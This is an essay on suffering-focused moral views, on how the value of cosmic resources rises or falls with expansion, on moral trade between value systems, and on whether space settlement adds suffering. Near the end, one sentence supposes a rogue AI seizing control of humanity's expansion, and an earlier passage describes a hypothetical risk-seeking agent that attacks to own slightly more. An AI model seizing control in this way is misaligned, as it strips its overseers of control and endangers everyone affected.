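# Suffering-focused values and the use of cosmic resources: zero or negative returns to expansion, and terms for compromise

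## What does it mean to ask how much a moral view gains from more resources?

Suffering-focused views are moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. People who hold them may want humanity or its successors to settle few other stars and galaxies in the distant future, or none, whereas people who think that the more happy lives there are, the better, have reason to want a great deal of settlement. The two groups could fight or compromise, and the terms of a compromise depend on how much each gains from having more of the universe's resources.

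Expansion means using more of the universe's matter and energy by settling other stars and galaxies. People usually picture it as a sphere growing outward from our galaxy as probes land, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill judge settlement beyond the solar system feasible, and likely if humanity survives. They also expect the first wave of settlers to capture essentially all the resources anyone will ever have, since a settled star system may be much easier to defend than to take. If they are right, the question of how to divide those resources comes up early.

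The sphere cannot grow forever. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and beyond a certain distance galaxies recede too fast for anything leaving now to catch them. *A Map of the Universe* puts that limit at a redshift of 1.69 (redshift measures how far cosmic expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Telescopes can see many galaxies beyond it. For a round trip, *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* puts the limit at a redshift of only 0.65. The philosopher Toby Ord named the region within reach the *affectable universe*, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats its radius as the total distance available for a journey. Each stage, including a stop to build the next craft, uses up as much of that distance as light could have covered in the same time.

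Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, a fifth as many. The difference doesn't affect the moral argument, because on either estimate the Milky Way, with its hundreds of billions of stars, is a very small part of the available resources.

### The shape of returns

Measuring how much a moral view gains from more resources requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill define one using gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. To value any other future, they ask what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, someone who holds the view would consider exactly as good. If the answer is 50%, that future has a value of 0.5. This method doesn't work for some moral views because they leave certain pairs of outcomes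 unranked, so the curves below do not apply to them.

A moral view's return to resources is the change in value, by that view's standards, when one more unit of resources becomes available. If V(r) is the value of the best outcome that someone could bring about with r units, the return to the nth unit is V(n) − V(n − 1). *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same kind of function for the resources an agent controls.

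The table measures resources in galaxies, with no galaxies worth 0 and the first galaxy worth 1. These two values are arbitrary, because only comparisons between differences in value are meaningful. The formulas are illustrations, since no moral view includes an equation.

| Shape | V(r) | First galaxy adds | Second adds | Third adds | Value of all 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 billion |
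| Concave, no ceiling | √r | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | about 141,000 |
| Bounded | (1 − 0.1ʳ)/0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 1.11 |
| Convex | 2ʳ − 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | a number some six billion digits long |

On a linear view, a second galaxy adds as much value as the first. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which says the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so a second galaxy of equally happy people doubles the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on such a view, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way, with nothing of great value elsewhere, would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

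A concave curve rises ever more slowly. Most people value money this way, and people who value something this way tend to be cautious about gambling with it. Suppose someone can choose between one galaxy for certain and a coin toss for two galaxies or none. On the square-root curve, the certain galaxy is worth 1 and the toss about 0.71, so someone with that view would decline the toss. On a linear view, the two options are worth the same.

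A bounded curve is a concave curve with a ceiling. The second galaxy in the table adds a tenth of what the first did, and all the later galaxies together add only about 0.011, roughly a ninth of what the second added. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia" suggests why someone might hold such a view. They imagine a hundred billion people at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose, wonderfully happy and free, with very little suffering among animals. Someone who regards that as most of what one could reasonably hope for would see little to gain from further resources.

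However, the effect of a ceiling depends on what it applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, and the universe already holds a vast number of other civilisations, then everything humanity could add covers only a short stretch of the curve, which is almost straight. Suppose, on the square-root curve, that a million galaxies elsewhere are already flourishing. Humanity's first galaxy then adds 0.0005, and its second adds the same amount to within a few parts in ten million. A view that looks modest about resources is therefore linear in practice. Only a ceiling on the *difference humanity makes* produces the pattern in the table, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think such ceilings face serious theoretical problems of their own.

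On a convex curve, each additional galaxy is worth more than the one before. The LessWrong post describes an agent whose value doubles with every extra unit, and imagines that it owns everything except one townhouse, whose occupant has a bomb that can destroy the accessible universe. The agent attacks even though its chance of success is one in eighty billion, because it values that chance of owning slightly more above keeping everything it has. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside as very implausible, noting that their holders would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner.

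How easily people can share depends on the shape of the curve. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to their first essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people would be content with the common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Using the numbers in the table, the first group gets 1 out of a possible 1.11, or about nine tenths, while the total utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion. An equal split would be far worse for the total utilitarians, who would lose half of what they could achieve, and the common-sense group would gain only 0.11.

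Two groups with linear views cannot divide resources so easily, because each galaxy that one takes is a full galaxy lost to the other. They can still gain if one use of resources satisfies both. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a society of beings who are very blissful, to satisfy those who care only about bliss, and also very wise, to satisfy those who care mainly about wisdom. They doubt that many linear views would fit together so well, since the best use of resources on each is likely to be highly specific. Groups with convex views have even less reason to share, because they do better on average by gambling for everything. If two agents on the doubling curve have ten galaxies between them, an equal split gives each 31 units of value, while a coin toss for all ten gives each an average of about 511.

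### Suffering-focused views and Popper's remark

Negative utilitarianism, the strictest of the suffering-focused views, holds that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. Other suffering-focused views give happiness some weight, but less than suffering, or hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. These differences affect what each view implies about expansion. The idea is older than its name, which the philosopher R. N. Smart introduced in 1958 in a critical reply to Karl Popper. Smart objected that, under this view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it.

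Popper's remark in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) was more modest. He wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that nothing similar calls on us to add to the happiness of a man who is doing well anyway. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, he also rejected the single scale on which pain is simply negative pleasure, and denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", with unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, spread as equally as possible. He meant this as a rule for governments. He feared that planners pursuing happiness would impose their own values on everyone else and excuse present misery for the sake of future bliss, whereas people can recognise misery and agree to fight it. In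 a passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces, he would leave happiness mainly to private initiative. Smart's objection treats Popper's rule as a way of ranking whole outcomes, and the rule implies something about what should happen to 20 billion galaxies only when it is read that way.

### Moral trade and the default outcome

People who disagree about morality can still trade with each other. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because the meat industry causes suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat, since he does not think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. Paul accepts what is to him a small inconvenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about.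 Victoria had been giving about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 per cent for the sake of the poor alone. Through the agreement, she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

A moral trade, in the sense that matters for dividing the cosmos, is an exchange that both parties judge an improvement by their own moral views. Ord calls this a "pure" moral trade. His definition of moral trade also includes any trade that differences in moral views make possible, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat.

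How much each party gains from an agreement depends on what they expect to happen without one. Ord plots every option open to the two parties on a graph, with its value on one party's view on the vertical axis and its value on the other's on the horizontal axis. One point is the default, the outcome they expect if they reach no agreement. A voluntary agreement must lie above and to the right of the default, or one of them would refuse. Its height above the default is the first party's gain, and its distance to the right is the second party's. The same bargain can therefore be excellent or worthless, depending on the default. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing by getting him to agree to it. She cannot be sure whether he was, and Ord points out that Paul may not know himself.

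The division of the galaxies works the same way. Suppose that without an agreement the two groups would compete, each with an even chance of winning everything. On the table's curves, the common-sense group's expected value is then about 0.56 and the total utilitarians' is 10 billion. The agreement gives the common-sense group 1 and the total utilitarians very nearly 20 billion, so both do far better by signing.

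Now suppose instead that the default is a peaceful equal split. The common-sense group would be handing over almost ten billion galaxies, and although it loses only a tenth of its value by doing so, it has good reason to ask for something in return. The total utilitarians can easily be generous, since leaving the common-sense group ten galaxies instead of one shrinks that group's loss to about one part in ten billion. If the total utilitarians were going to take everything regardless, the common-sense group would have no galaxies to bargain with, and would have to find something else the others want or rely on their goodwill. The final division of galaxies could be the same in all three cases, but which group is doing the other a favour would differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the result of any bargain depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what happens without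 an agreement, and that both can change over time.

### Views without a rising curve

All four curves in the table rise throughout, some steeply and some barely. People who think about bargaining tend to take this for granted. In the discussion under *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, one participant observes that an agent's value is generally a strictly increasing function of its resources, so the agent always does best with as many resources as possible. The assumption is natural for money and for both groups in the Milky Way example.

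The question does not fit every moral view. A lifeless galaxy contains no suffering, so if only suffering counts, filling it with perfectly happy people does not change its value, and one miserable life among them lowers it. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, from certain suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement might be a moral catastrophe however people divided up the stars, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone with this view gains when others leave resources alone. They would gain nothing from getting the Milky Way as their share, and every galaxy that others settle may count as a loss.

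## Which suffering-focused views assign zero returns, and which assign negative ones?

V(r), the best that someone could achieve with r units of resources, never falls as r grows, because anyone who controls an extra galaxy can leave it empty. But the value of using the resources can fall. The return to use is the change in value, by a view's own standards, when someone uses one more unit.

Suppose that using one galaxy produces h units of happiness and s units of suffering, so that s is the suffering density of that use. Suppose also that a view requires N units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. N is the view's exchange rate, and

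return to use = h − N × s.

The return is zero when N equals h/s, positive when N is lower and negative when N is higher. The table compares a galaxy free of suffering with one that has a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

| View | h = 1,000, s = 0 | h = 1,000, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (N = 1) | 1,000 | 999 |
| N = 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| N = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| N = 10,000 | 1,000 | −9,000 |
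| Negative utilitarianism | 0 | −1 |

Negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so it has no exchange rate and the return is −s. The weighted views approach this limit as N grows. Dividing their formula by N doesn't change its sign and gives h/N − s, where the first term shrinks toward zero.

The sign of the return depends on facts as well as values. If better design cut the suffering in the right-hand column to a tenth of a unit, the return for someone with N = 1,000 would rise from zero to 900. For a negative utilitarian, better design cannot raise the return above zero unless the settlers also reduce suffering somewhere else.

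### Views on which new happiness adds nothing

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord calls negative utilitarianism "absolute" when it counts only suffering. Its main support is Popper's remark about the moral appeal of suffering. Ord finds the theory "devastatingly callous" and objects with a story about a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people would keep only the mild pleasures of listening to muzak and eating potatoes, and you alone can decide whether this happens. Nobody suffers either way, so absolute negative utilitarianism gives you no reason to prevent the loss, although it would leave everyone far worse off.

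The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* defends suffering-focused views partly by comparing them with classical utilitarianism. If happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, as classical utilitarians believe, then creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit as long as it made enough very happy people even happier. This is a fair point about the alternatives, but it does not explain why we should be indifferent to losing the utopia.

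Gloor (2017) comes closer to an explanation in *Tranquilism*. Tranquilism is a theory of well-being with Buddhist and Epicurean roots. It holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, where a craving is a consciously felt need for the present experience to be different. Pleasure is useful because it drives cravings out of awareness, but deep contentment without intense pleasure is just as good. On this view, if the people with the potatoes crave nothing else, their experience is already as good as it can be for them.

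Gloor's argument rests on how motivation feels. In one example, you are lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half asleep, when you learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, and you would forget the whole thing afterwards. You might go because you want a life with much pleasure in it, or because imagining the pleasure makes you crave it. But staying in bed also seems perfectly acceptable. Gloor adds that a distraction often ends a craving as well as the craved thing would, which suggests that the problem was the craving and not the missing pleasure.

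The hardest cases for tranquilism are the peaks of life, such as holding one's newborn child or reuniting with a lost love. Gloor replies that much of their appeal comes from what they mean within a person's life and goals. If fake memories and trickery produced the same feelings, much of that appeal would be lost, and the comparison would begin to resemble one between pizza and potatoes. Gloor more or less concedes that this reply fits some people's intuitions better than others'. He does not offer tranquilism as a complete morality, and allows that people's goals may matter as well as their experiences.

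For new lives, however, he concludes that creating happy beings is never intrinsically valuable. On tranquilism alone, a galaxy of people without cravings therefore has a return of zero. Being without cravings is a demanding standard, because tight shoes, mild thirst and boredom all involve them. Lives that most people would describe as free of suffering would have a positive s by this measure, and so a negative return.

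Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, published in 1998, has the same structure but concerns preferences. A frustrated preference is bad, and a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference. Fehige imagines painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. She gains a satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour.

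On this view, creating a person with a wonderful life and one small unfulfilled wish makes the world worse, which is the obvious objection to it. A defender can reply that someone who never exists has no wishes and misses nothing. The view does not imply that the person's death would be desirable once she is alive, since dying would frustrate many of her preferences. Settling a new galaxy has zero return if every wish there is fulfilled and a negative return otherwise. Preferences can go unfulfilled without anyone noticing, so even a galaxy without felt suffering could have a negative return.

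Some people reach a similar result while caring a great deal about happiness. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s and 1970s that we should make people happy, but that creating additional happy people is morally neutral. Yet nearly everyone thinks it wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but misery. Jeff McMahan named this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. One argument for it is that a miserable child can complain of having been created, whereas if a happy child is never created, nobody exists to complain.

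Under the Asymmetry, happiness counts in full for people who would exist anyway. Settlement could therefore have a positive return at first, if people alive today would enjoy it. But nearly all the inhabitants of 20 billion galaxies would be new people, whose happy lives would count as neutral and whose miserable lives would count as bad. If neutral lives cannot offset bad ones, settling a galaxy with even a few miserable inhabitants has a negative return, however well the others live.

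John Broome raised the best-known difficulty, which concerns what "neutral" means. If adding a moderately happy person leaves a world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a much happier life, then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good, although the second is clearly better for her. A defender can avoid this contradiction by saying that adding her makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. The return to a galaxy of happy people then has no numerical value, not even zero, since zero would mean equally good. The view therefore joins those that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

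Teo Ajantaival groups several of these positions as minimalist axiologies, theories that rank outcomes only by how little they contain of something bad, whether suffering, craving or frustrated preferences. Critics say this leaves friendship, knowledge and joy without value. Minimalists reply that such things have great value through what they do for other people, and that imagining a happy life in isolation hides most of that value. On these views, the return from settling a galaxy is at most zero if its inhabitants have no effect on anyone else, but it can be positive if they relieve suffering elsewhere.

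### Views on which happiness counts but cannot always outweigh suffering

One simple answer to Ord's story about the utopia is to let happiness decide between outcomes that contain equal suffering. On what Ord calls the lexical view, happiness has value, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters are the same. Clark Wolf has defended a position of this kind for questions about population. A flawless galaxy then has a positive return, so someone who accepts the lexical view would want all 20 billion, provided that nobody in any of them ever suffered.

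Ord replies with an example in which an inhabitant of the utopia pricks her thumb on a rose thorn but judges that the scent of the rose makes up for the pain. The lexical view would still require reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the prick. On this view, the return to using resources also changes abruptly, dropping from a large positive value to a negative one at the first pinprick.

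Most people drawn to the lexical view adopt a weaker version with a threshold. They accept that enough happiness outweighs a pinprick, but hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could outweigh it. Ord mentions the writer David Pearce, who believes that no amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

Ord objects with a continuity argument. A long series of pains can run from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If a million people suffering one pain is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering the next, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks. The same reasoning applies if we remove people one at a time until one pinprick is left. A happy year of life outweighs that pinprick, and adding happiness in small steps should eventually produce something good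 enough to outweigh a million people in agony. To resist this, a defender of thresholds must accept that a tiny increase in pain somewhere in the series makes things infinitely worse, that one additional pinprick does, or that some small improvement cannot be achieved by any further amount of happiness.

Simon Knutsson (2016), who considers Ord's essay an inadequate guide to negative utilitarianism, points to versions on which additional happiness is worth less and less. *Against negative utilitarianism* quotes this reply. Suppose H units of happiness are worth H/(1 + H), which never reaches 1, while each unit of suffering subtracts 1. Then no amount of happiness can outweigh two units of suffering, although neither curve has a jump. This is the last of Ord's three options, and he finds it very unintuitive. But anyone who thinks a flourishing Milky Way would be most of what one could hope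 for already accepts a very similar view.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches the threshold view from premises that many people accept for other reasons. There are two main ones:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives someone adds to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

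He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

To prove this, suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as k barely bad lives. Then, for any m, m tortured lives would be at least as good as m × k barely bad lives, which for some m contradicts the premise about torture. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. By the other premise, adding any number of excellent lives together with enough barely bad lives makes things worse. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so no number of excellent lives can make up for adding it.

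On this view, a galaxy with a trillion excellent lives and one tortured life has a negative return. Mogensen does not endorse the view, and he considers ways to avoid it. One is to hold that some lives are so excellent that adding them justifies adding any number of barely bad ones. He regards the view's apparent support for extinction as its most serious drawback, but notes that the threshold might be so low that it is uncertain whether anyone will ever live a life below it. The return to a typical galaxy could then be positive on a threshold view, as it is for a total utilitarian.

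### Exchange rates and the dispute over units

Weighted views, shown in the table's middle rows, avoid both the utopia and the rose thorn objections. On these views, enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, but it takes more than it would if the two were weighted equally. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists Jamie Mayerfeld among the philosophers who have defended such a view. Weighted views are attractive because many people doubt that an hour of ecstasy could make up for an hour of torture, but would not give up a utopia to prevent a pricked thumb.

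Ord objects that N may not mean anything. Saying that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness requires units for comparing amounts of the two, and there are no natural ones. If the units are defined by moral importance, a unit of happiness matters exactly as much as a unit of suffering, so N is 1 by definition. The units could instead be defined by how much each contributes to a person's own well-being.

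That choice leads to what Ord considers the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism. People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by their own well-being. With N = 10, the return is 10 − 50, or −40, so the exchange counts as morally bad even though it benefits everyone.

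The choice of units for happiness does not affect the sign of the return. Halving the unit doubles h, and it also doubles N, because outweighing a given pain now takes twice as many units. The expression h − N × s doubles, and its sign stays the same. A person who can say how many happy years would make up for a day of agony can therefore say whether a given galaxy is worth settling. She needs some benchmark, though, to say whether her N is high.

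Ord's argument about the gym and the bus is strong if the benchmark is the trade-offs people make within their own lives. A defender could reply, following Popper, that suffering gets extra weight only when one person suffers and another benefits. That would be the usual case in a settled galaxy, since the few who were miserable would mostly be different people from those whose lives were wonderful. But the theory would then depend on who is happy and who suffers, as well as on the totals.

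### How an ordinary view can acquire negative returns

A view that gives suffering no more weight than happiness still gives expansion a negative return if the value of additional good things diminishes sooner than the badness of additional bad things.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of building a ceiling into a moral view. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads (b) from the goods (g) and applies a curve (v) to the result, giving v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies one curve to the goods and another to the bads, then adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b). They find separate aggregation more natural.

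The difference is very large at cosmic scale. Suppose that goods and bads count equally and that the common-sense utopia, which fits around one star, is at least halfway to the upper limit on goods. Now suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad ends. Those bads use one star system's worth of resources, so they are at least halfway to the limit on badness. Even if the goods come arbitrarily close to their limit, the total is less than half of what was achievable.

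With joint aggregation, the same civilisation loses practically nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think joint aggregation is too lenient in other cases. Suppose N units of good exactly balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads, N million galaxies of goods and one common-sense utopia around a single star would then count as mostly great, even though it would be no better than extinction without that utopia.

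They also doubt that badness has a limit at all, since someone could seemingly always make a terrible future twice as bad by making it bigger. A simple formula combines a ceiling on goods with suffering that adds up without limit:

V(r) = 1 − e⁻ʳ − 0.001r

Here r is the number of galaxies people use. The value of the goods is 1 − e⁻ʳ, which never exceeds 1, and each galaxy used adds 0.001 of suffering. For the first small amount of settlement, good outweighs bad by about a thousand to one. The first whole galaxy adds a net 0.631 and the second 0.232. The seventh adds about 0.0006, and the eighth subtracts about 0.0004.

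V peaks where its slope, e⁻ʳ − 0.001, is zero. This happens at r = ln 1,000, or about 6.9 galaxies, where V is about 0.992. Each galaxy beyond the peak has a negative return. V itself turns negative near r = 1,000, where the accumulated suffering cancels everything good, and it is about −20 million if all 20 billion galaxies are used.

Returns with this shape are single-peaked, meaning that one amount is best and both more and less are worse. At any point, another unit of happiness is worth only e⁻ʳ, so it takes eʳ units to outweigh one unit of suffering. This exchange rate, N, starts at 1, the same as a total utilitarian's, and reaches 1,000 when r is 6.9. Someone with modest and quite common opinions about a good future can therefore come to agree with someone strongly suffering-focused about the ninth galaxy.

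Safeguards, which are rules, designs or practices that lower the suffering density, help much less here than with a fixed exchange rate. Cutting the suffering per galaxy a thousandfold would move the point where the total turns negative from about 1,000 galaxies to about a million, but the best number of galaxies would rise only from 6.9 to 13.8.

MacAskill's draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. He compares the space of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by small lamps. Each new experience brightens its own spot and those nearby, but every spot has a maximum brightness. Further copies of one blissful life therefore add less and less, while a new kind of joy adds a lot. The view applies separate aggregation spot by spot, with positive and negative experiences lighting separate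 wheels. The value of the world is the brightness of the positive wheel minus that of the negative one.

By default MacAskill treats the two wheels symmetrically. He illustrates brightness with the function x/(x + 1), and applying it to a single kind of happiness and a single kind of suffering, with the suffering again a thousandth as large, gives

V(r) = r/(1 + r) − 0.001r/(1 + 0.001r).

The total peaks at about 32 galaxies. Returns are negative after that, but because suffering also saturates, the total falls toward zero without going below it. A civilisation could delay the peak by creating new kinds of happiness, which is what MacAskill hopes for.

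He discusses two departures from symmetry. The first lets bads add up without limit, as in the e⁻ʳ formula. He objects that someone maximising expected value would then be "fanatically devoted" to avoiding even tiny chances of the worst outcomes. The second limits both badness and goodness but sets a higher limit for badness. That commits him to a weak kind of threshold view, on which no population of good lives could outweigh some sufficiently large and varied population of suffering ones. He is not sure whether this is a defect.

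Any limit on badness leads to a problem MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". If a world already contains enough of some kind of agony, adding vastly more of it makes almost no difference, so adding it along with one barely happy life could be an improvement. On the symmetric version, the return to a badly run galaxy would approach zero when conditions were already terrible. MacAskill replies that any view with a limit on badness has similar implications under uncertainty, and that very high limits would confine the problem to astronomical numbers of near-copies. He still considers very bad worlds the strongest argument against his own proposal.

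### Downside-focused views

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. Tranquilism, antifrustrationism, weighted views and asymmetric concern for new people may all lead to a downside focus. Views that count inequality or the violation of rights as bad, as well as suffering, may too.

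Whether a view is upside-focused or downside-focused depends on facts as well as values. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could be downside-focused if preventing suffering turned out to be much easier than creating happiness, and someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight could be upside-focused if a very good future were easy to achieve.

To show the range, Gloor imagines a "flawed paradise" of astronomical size in which most lives are happy and, say, 1 per cent are constantly miserable. People with upside-focused views would rank it close to a perfect paradise. People with weakly downside-focused views might rank it about level with the present world continuing indefinitely on Earth, and people with strongly downside-focused views would rank it well below that. If each miserable life contains as much suffering as each other life contains happiness, h/s is 99,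 and anyone whose N is above 99 would assign such a settlement a negative return.

Being downside-focused does not settle whether the returns to using cosmic resources are positive or negative, however. On a weakly downside-focused view, a perfect paradise across many galaxies may be much better than a perfect paradise on Earth. The view is downside-focused because the distance from the present world down to astronomical suffering is greater still. Someone with N = 100 who expected a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering would favor settling every new galaxy, but might still spend all her money on preventing the ones with the most suffering.

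## Would settling space add suffering on balance?

Two people who weigh happiness and suffering in exactly the same way can still disagree about whether to settle another galaxy, because one of them expects more suffering there than the other does. They may also disagree about what the settlers would do for anyone already suffering elsewhere. If each unit of resources that settlers use lets them relieve q units of suffering outside their own settlement, the relief counts in favour of settling, and the return to use becomes

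h − N × (s − q).

For a negative utilitarian, the return is just q − s, so even the strictest suffering-focused view favours expansion if settlers relieve more suffering than they cause.

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) compares the ratio of good to bad that a person expects the future to contain with her exchange rate, meaning how much good she thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. To find the exchange rate, he borrows a thought experiment that asks for the smallest x at which you would create a world where x people live in a kind and wise utopia while 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers a million requires 10,000 utopian lives for each life of agony. The expected ratio is harder to find because no one has observed a settled star system.

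### How settlement could add suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011), Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, describes several ways that settling space could increase it. One is by spreading wildlife, either by terraforming planets (making them habitable) or by scattering capsules of simple life across the galaxy. Many wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so a new biosphere would contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik suspects that terraforming will hardly matter, because it would take thousands of years and he expects digital minds, which don't need a breathable atmosphere, much sooner. He worries more about the capsules because they are easy to send.

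Settlers could also create suffering inside computers. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens are probably like, and rivals might simulate wars in fine detail before fighting them. Tomasik adds that people might run huge numbers of useful learning algorithms that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer. He calls these suffering subroutines. Whether software can suffer is controversial, but Gloor argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that at this scale even a credence of 5 per cent or less would matter a great deal.

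Tomasik's main argument concerns energy. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that harvested more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does. If it captured all of the light, and each unit of energy produced only a millionth of the suffering that the same energy produces in the Earth's biosphere, total suffering would still be about two thousand times higher than it is now. Tomasik would therefore expect settlement to add suffering even if every planet within reach held miserable animals and the settlers were committed to helping them. He allows an exception if computation produces so little suffering per unit of energy that this offsets the increase in scale. The main uncertainty in the argument is whether future computing will be like that, since useful computation might involve no feeling at all.

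None of this requires anyone to want suffering, but some people do. Gloor lists sadism among the historical causes of suffering, along with hatred of outsiders, indifference, conflict and Darwinian competition. He thinks sadism may account for little of today's suffering but could account for more once technology makes cruelty easier.

Distance might make conflict more common. Gottlieb cites an analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires which suggests that a government can hold together only if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. He concludes that no government could reach much beyond half a light-year. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so its settlers could come to hold any values, and nobody on Earth could enforce a rule against cruelty there. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects such separation to make people culturally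 and eventually biologically alien to one another, and to lead to more violent wars between them. In those wars, one side could create suffering to carry out a threat. Gottlieb thinks Deudney may be right about this, but replies that nanotechnology and cybernetic modification will arrive whether or not anyone settles space, so settlement has to be compared with what would happen if everyone stayed on Earth.

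Settlement can also go wrong without conflict. Gottlieb describes a scenario in which 10 billion people live on Earth roughly as they do today, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt at terraforming, and half a million on Mars have bone disease and radiation damage. He would still prefer this to an Earth-only future, as long as the lives on Venus and Mars are worth living. Someone with a high enough exchange rate N would not, because when N is much above 1, a life in which happiness only narrowly exceeds suffering counts as a loss.

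### Tomasik's 70 per cent

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that if humans or their descendants colonise space, they will cause more suffering than they reduce. He bases this figure on personal judgement rather than a model. He doesn't count happiness, so a total utilitarian could accept his estimate and still favour settling space. He also leaves out any compromise by which people worried about suffering might get settlers to behave better.

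Part of the other 30 per cent comes from what David Pearce calls cosmic rescue missions, in which probes travel to other planets to relieve the suffering of the animals there. This is the clearest case in which q is above zero. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts it will have much effect. Nobody has found any aliens, and if they exist, most are probably more like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people would not want to pay unless they could also mine the planets. Gloor also thinks that failing to relieve astronomical suffering is a less likely danger than creating it, because the observable universe looks empty.

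New knowledge might also help. Tomasik sees perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that many ordinary physical processes contain suffering. If so, a technically advanced civilisation might re-engineer them without giving up much that anyone values. He also thinks a society that reflected carefully on morality might come to see suffering as he does or show him that he was mistaken, and he counts either possibility as a reason to want such a society to exist. He doesn't expect one, because power has historically gone to whoever was best at taking it.

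His most detailed reason for uncertainty is that somebody else may settle our part of the universe if we don't. Suppose human settlement would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement 1 unit. If aliens would come in our absence with probability P, staying at home causes P units of expected suffering, so settling is better when P is above 0.5. But humans may lose control of their own expansion, perhaps to a rogue AI or to competition that favours the ruthless. If the chance of that is one half, and the result is as bad as alien settlement, the expected harm of starting out from Earth rises to

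0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and P has to exceed 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the view that suffering-focused altruists should welcome human survival, states the same condition more generally. If other settlers would be x times as bad as humans, and would come with probability p if humans died out, human settlement is the lesser evil only when x is greater than 1/p. He calls even this condition slightly too generous to humanity. Another species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions. By then the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of reach, so later settlers could do less harm than the formula assumes.

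### Why the probability leaves the sign open

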